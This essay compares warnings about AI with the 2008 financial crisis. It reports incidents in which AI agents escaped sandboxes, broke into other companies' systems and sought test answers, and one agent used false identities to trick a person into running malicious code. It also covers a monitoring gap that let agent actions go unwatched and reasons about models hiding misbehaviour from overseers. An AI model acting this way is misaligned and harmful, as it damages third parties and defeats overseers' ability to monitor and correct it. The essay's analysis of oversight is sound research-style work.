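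UK AISI has described one such discovery. It used a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations, and warned that the monitor's counts were only a lower bound. It also reported that a model tried so persistently to cheat on one cyber security test that it set off a security alert in the institute's own systems. The test was impossible to solve because staff had set it up wrongly.

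## How far the financial crisis is a guide to warning signs from AI

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether accidents like that security alert will come early enough, and be clear enough, to change what companies and governments do. They call a harmful but limited event a warning shot if it shows that a larger danger is real. The near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 was a warning shot for finance.

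### Whether warnings will come, and whether people will act

The hopeful view is that AI systems will fail in limited ways before they can fail catastrophically, and that these failures will frighten people into acting. Sputnik is an example of a shock that led to action. Americans already knew that Soviet science was strong, but Congress acted only after the satellite's launch in October 1957. It passed a large education act within a year and roughly tripled the National Science Foundation's budget by 1959. However, the shock led the United States to race, while people who want AI warnings to work usually hope for caution.

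Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that no event would settle whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, was near. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought this was because nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone acts calm and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm helps mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

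Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs but no clear alarm, because a sceptic could always explain an advance away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that computers had improved and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. He also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers, who agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions.

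Katja Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI, disputed the importance he gave to alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed where they were even when a fire alarm rang. She thought groups usually escape danger more messily, with worry rising in steps as one person remarks on a smell, another agrees and a third goes to look. Concern about the ozone layer spread this way from a few researchers to a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, after which several countries banned some of the chemicals responsible. Grace accepted that embarrassment makes people too slow to act, and she was not sure this process was good enough for AI.

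She also noted that when people build a fire alarm, they decide in advance how much smoke should set it off and what everyone must then do. They can be cautious without looking frightened because nothing is burning yet. The 2001 subprime guidance included a modest version of this, a threshold for closer scrutiny, but it did not cover most lenders.

The history of finance partly supports both writers. Examiners in New York who waited to hear their boss's opinion behaved much like the students in the smoke experiment. Concern about mortgages did rise in steps, as Grace would expect, from the thrift supervisor's warnings in 1998 to the guidance of 2006, but it rose more slowly than the danger.

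Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they answered "Maybe" and doubted that society would make good use of them. They contrasted AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking cooling pipe, and later succeeded in six of seven attempted Moon landings. In their view, AI developers cannot trace bad behaviour to its cause like this, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

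Yudkowsky and Soares also expected people to draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. An AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survived would probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a disease, developers might conclude that the world needed better AI to defend against disease. They thought governments tend to respond to a shock with plans they already have, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

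The history of finance gives some reason to doubt that warning signs from AI would lead to an adequate response. Two years after Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, Congress confirmed that much private trading in derivatives would stay largely unregulated. The failures of the banks Keystone and Superior did lead to new guidance, but it was about first-loss slices, which had caused those failures.

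Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a slower danger, in which AI systems learn by trial and error to improve whatever people can measure, and the measures gradually stop reflecting what people want. A police force run this way might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors might own ever more profitable companies without any real influence over them. People would be getting richer, and reasonable people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, so "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure.

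Christiano thought this slow loss might end abruptly. Some AI systems might behave well only because good behaviour earned them influence. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them might stop behaving well at once, when society already depended on them too much to recover. He added that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Something similar happened in finance in 2005, when Kohn took the Federal Reserve's success in handling earlier market crises as a reason for confidence.

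An important difference between his slow loss and the bankers' is that the bankers relied on short-term debt, so every few weeks banks and their vehicles had to find out whether lenders still trusted them. When lenders stopped in August 2007, everyone could see it. A police force that hides crime from its own statistics faces no such regular test.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They carried out more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking in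 Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test they were taking.

The main dates below come from the companies' announcements and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that led to the attack appears in OpenAI's research environment |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were responsible, and says so publicly |
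| 30 July | Anthropic discloses break-ins by its own models |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused part of its training for two weeks |
| 3 September | OpenAI starts to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after another escape |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

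Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed, and failed to act on, several indications that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. It was also slow to connect the attack with its agents. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructed what happened from a talk the company gave. OpenAI found out that it was responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

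Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by UK AISI, counted more than 300 cases of AI systems evading human control in July, nearly twice June's figure. But Dagens PS's *Centralbankschefen varnar* (2026) notes that the project counts public posts on the social network X. News of the Hugging Face attack probably led more people to post about such cases, so the count reflects public attention as well as the number of cases, as did the rising reports of mortgage fraud before 2008.

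Companies acted within weeks of the July attack, but the pauses were short and the fixes incomplete. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause that followed to agents that had probed government websites, and described it as OpenAI's second in three months. The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training. It also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

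Governments reached the accord ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, which was fast compared with the more than nine years American supervisors took to turn guidance on subprime borrowers' incomes into a binding rule. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. In that respect it is more like the SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks than the subprime rule, and the agency's chairman eventually admitted that the programme had not worked.

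OpenAI's speed is harder to compare with that of supervisors, because OpenAI was in the position of a bank. The better-run banks began to share worries about mortgages in mid-2006 and cut their holdings over the following year. OpenAI paused about three months after the first signs. The banks and OpenAI both acted once insiders believed their own firm was in trouble, which is easier than restraining a profitable firm from outside.

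The year's events fit none of the four views completely. Limited failures came first and prompted action, as the hopeful view predicts, but that action was not enough to prevent another escape two months later. Yudkowsky expected people to be too embarrassed to act together. The accord is some evidence against this, since the heads of rival companies publicly agreed that their technology needed controls. He was right that the evidence would remain open to dispute, since anyone inclined to dismiss the July attack could say that the agents were only trying to pass a test.

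Yudkowsky and Soares had described humanity's response to earlier signs as a collective shrug, but the response in the summer of 2026 was different. OpenAI produced a 37-page account of the attack, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced 91 more pages. These reports are closer to an air-crash investigation than Yudkowsky and Soares expected from the industry. However, they reconstruct what the agents did, which does not establish which part of their training made them do it.

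Christiano's view that the loss is gradual is the hardest to test, because it concerns what people fail to notice, but his remark about small failures does apply. If OpenAI's repairs stop the careless escapes, incidents will become rarer even if the models are no safer.

### Writers who compare AI with 2008

Many comparisons between AI and the financial crisis are about money. Constantin (2026) reported in *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* that the Bank for International Settlements was concerned about AI companies' spending, their circular financing deals and their poorly disclosed pledges of assets. Samuel Hanson, one of the economists who identified the R-zone, said in The Business Times' *Why the AI boom may pose more peril to US markets* that "the lights are flashing orange" for the AI investment boom. These warnings are about lending to AI companies, and they could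 prove right even if every model behaved perfectly.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned finance ministers and central bankers in a letter that many jurisdictions lacked protocols for developing and releasing advanced AI models, and that cyberattacks could spread through a closely connected financial system. *The AI bubble and warnings of doom*, in The Week, quotes the letter.

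*Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026) compares the structure of the financial and AI industries. Mendonca is a former McKinsey partner, and Baily once chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers. They wrote that before 2008, officials assumed risk was widely spread when it was concentrated, and no agency had a complete picture. In AI, three companies have roughly 88% of the market for selling language models to businesses, and one Taiwanese firm dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips.

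They concluded that regulators should copy the reasoning behind the post-crisis reforms, but that none of the tools would transfer directly, because an AI system's training data and computing capacity are a different kind of thing from a bank's assets, which can be valued. They proposed that regulators identify the AI providers that finance depends on, require backup systems instead of extra capital, and test what would happen if several AI-driven failures occurred at once. They called the financial risk manageable and considered job losses a greater danger.

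The last of those tests would correct a mistake New York Fed staff admitted in 2008, when they said they had rarely tested for trouble that struck every bank at once. But Mendonca and Baily were mainly concerned with a provider that stops working. A backup is less useful against a model that keeps working but misbehaves, especially if the backup model has the same fault.

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) compared the summer's AI incidents with the evidence that people had before the attacks of 2001, the Challenger space shuttle explosion, the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Its author, Jen Easterly, who ran the US government's cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, argued that in each case the signs were available but nobody put them together in a way that prompted action. She proposed a weekly council of AI companies and security officials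 to consider the most dangerous plausible explanation of the latest signs.

The New York Fed's financial risk committee was somewhat like the council Easterly proposes, and it recommended no action on subprime lending. His proposal would partly address that problem, because the council would report to one senior White House official with the authority to order more testing or an emergency response. That official could still decide not to use the authority, as the Federal Reserve did with the subprime lenders in holding companies.

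Yudkowsky and Soares did not discuss the 2008 crisis, but their argument gives a reason to reject the comparison altogether. People recovered from the financial crisis and learned from it, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligent AI, nobody would survive to learn from that disaster.

### Where the two cases are alike

Overseers in both cases relied on what the firm was willing to show them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, so the independent review did not cover its beginning. In October METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from an earlier pilot review,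 including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Bank examiners depended on the banks they examined just as much as METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI. The examiners were worse off in one respect, because their reports on particular banks were confidential. METR and Redwood could publish, so readers can give their findings less weight to allow for the limits that OpenAI set.

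In both finance and AI, a record without disasters can reassure people. Easterly observed that the summer's incidents are easy to dismiss because none did serious harm. Kohn had drawn similar reassurance from the mild recession of 2001. OpenAI's account of its autumn tests, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, reports that the company's agents escaped restricted environments and reached the live internet, but that it found no route they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is real but limited evidence in favour of the monitors, since a capable model may not need a trivial route.

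Commercial pressure also works similarly. An AI company that stops training alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that continue, much as Rajan's cautious fund manager loses clients during a boom. OpenAI released its new flagship model in the three weeks between its first and second pauses. Christiano expected the same pressure on governments, because a state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

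How people classify a warning also affects how they respond to it, as it did when Federal Reserve officials treated subprime complaints as a consumer matter. A company that treated the July attack purely as a security problem would only close the holes the agents had used. OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security, which obliges the company to ask why the agents exploited those holes.

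### Where they differ

Overseers of AI can repeat a test as often as their resources allow. Analysts in 2005 had only 33 years of house prices, too few to rule out a 9% yearly chance of a fall. A laboratory that runs a model 10,000 times without an escape can rule out a chance of escape above about 0.03% per run with similar confidence. This is a large advantage if the test runs resemble real use, but a much smaller one if the model recognises them as tests.

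Developers can also keep an exact copy of an AI model, put it back in the same situation and change one detail, whereas nobody could rerun Lehman's last week under a different capital rule. They can look at the numbers inside the model too, but Yudkowsky and Soares think developers learn little from this, because they grow models rather than design them part by part. An examiner with every input and output of a bank's CDO model was in a similar position. Most of this access belongs to the company, so an outside supervisor would have to ask for it.

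Deliberate concealment could remove much of the benefit of testing. Some bankers and borrowers lied, but mortgages did not behave better when an examiner was looking. Suppose an overseer thinks a new model is probably well behaved, but might be careless or might be hiding its misbehaviour. The overseer then watches it for some months and sees nothing wrong:

| Kind of model | Starting probability | Chance of a clean month | Probability after one clean month | After twelve |
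|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well behaved | 80% | 95% | 90.7% | 94.1% |
| Careless | 15% | 20% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Hiding its misbehaviour | 5% | 95% | 5.7% | 5.9% |

A clean record correctly removes the worry that an AI system is careless, so overall confidence in the system rises. But however long the record becomes, it does not reduce the chance that the system is concealing something. Christiano made the related point that giving more influence to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy for a system that seeks influence.

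The 2026 incidents are mixed evidence on whether models do this. A Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI's agents seem to have been pursuing the test they had been given. But they communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorised, and an Anthropic agent used invented identities to try to trick a person into running malicious code. Models can therefore already try to deceive outsiders to finish a task, though deceiving their own developers over a long period would be a further step.

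Supervisors also have much less time to respond to AI. Five American agencies took nine months to finalise their draft guidance on risky mortgages. OpenAI's agents broke into another company a little over two months after the first signs of the behaviour. A warning that arrives in time for a financial supervisor could therefore be useless to someone supervising AI at the same pace. Automated monitoring can save some time, but someone still has to decide what to do about an alert.

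For relying on warnings, the most important difference between the financial crisis and AI is whether people can recover after recognising a problem too late. In 2008 governments stood outside the banking system and could rescue it with public money. The crisis did terrible harm, but supervisors who had recognised the problem far too late could still repair much of the damage and write better rules. Recovering from an AI failure would similarly depend on people being able to switch a system off and manage without it. They could still do so in July, when Hugging Face contained the intrusion. Christiano worries that people may gradually lose this ability. He imagined military leaders issuing an order and finding that the automated forces ignored it.

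If he is right, people must recognise the loss while they can still recover from it, which financial supervisors never had to do. The main disagreement behind the debate is whether AI will reach the point where people can no longer recover. Someone who thinks it will not can reasonably treat 2008 as a model of how badly things might go, and expect to learn from failures as bank supervisors did.

### Reasoning from one bad ending

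People study 2008 because it ended badly, which limits what we can learn from it about warnings. A writer looking for an ignored warning will find one whether officials ignore 10% of sound warnings or 90%, so the example cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. Even among countries in the R-zone, about 60% had no financial crisis in the next three years, and those cases do not get official inquiries.

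Grace's ozone example has the opposite bias, since she was looking for cases in which people became concerned without an alarm. The ozone and subprime cases show that people sometimes act on ambiguous evidence and sometimes don't, but they don't show how likely people are to act on such evidence about AI.

Another difficulty, raised by Yudkowsky, is that people who know the outcome also know which signs mattered. Newspapers from before the first flights contain both confident enthusiasm and confident scepticism, and readers at the time could not tell which to believe. The Federal Reserve's committee had the same problem in June 2005, when it heard Minehan's worry about untested credit instruments and Bies's reassurance about bank capital.

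He also wrote that if people could watch a thousand Earths develop AI, they might learn which signs were reliable. With only one Earth, researchers could still reduce the bias by recording warnings about AI as people make them, including the date and what each person expected to happen, and following up all of them. The Loss of Control Observatory already records incidents. A list that also included warnings that came to nothing would let researchers calculate how often warnings proved correct, which nobody could do for American finance in 2005.
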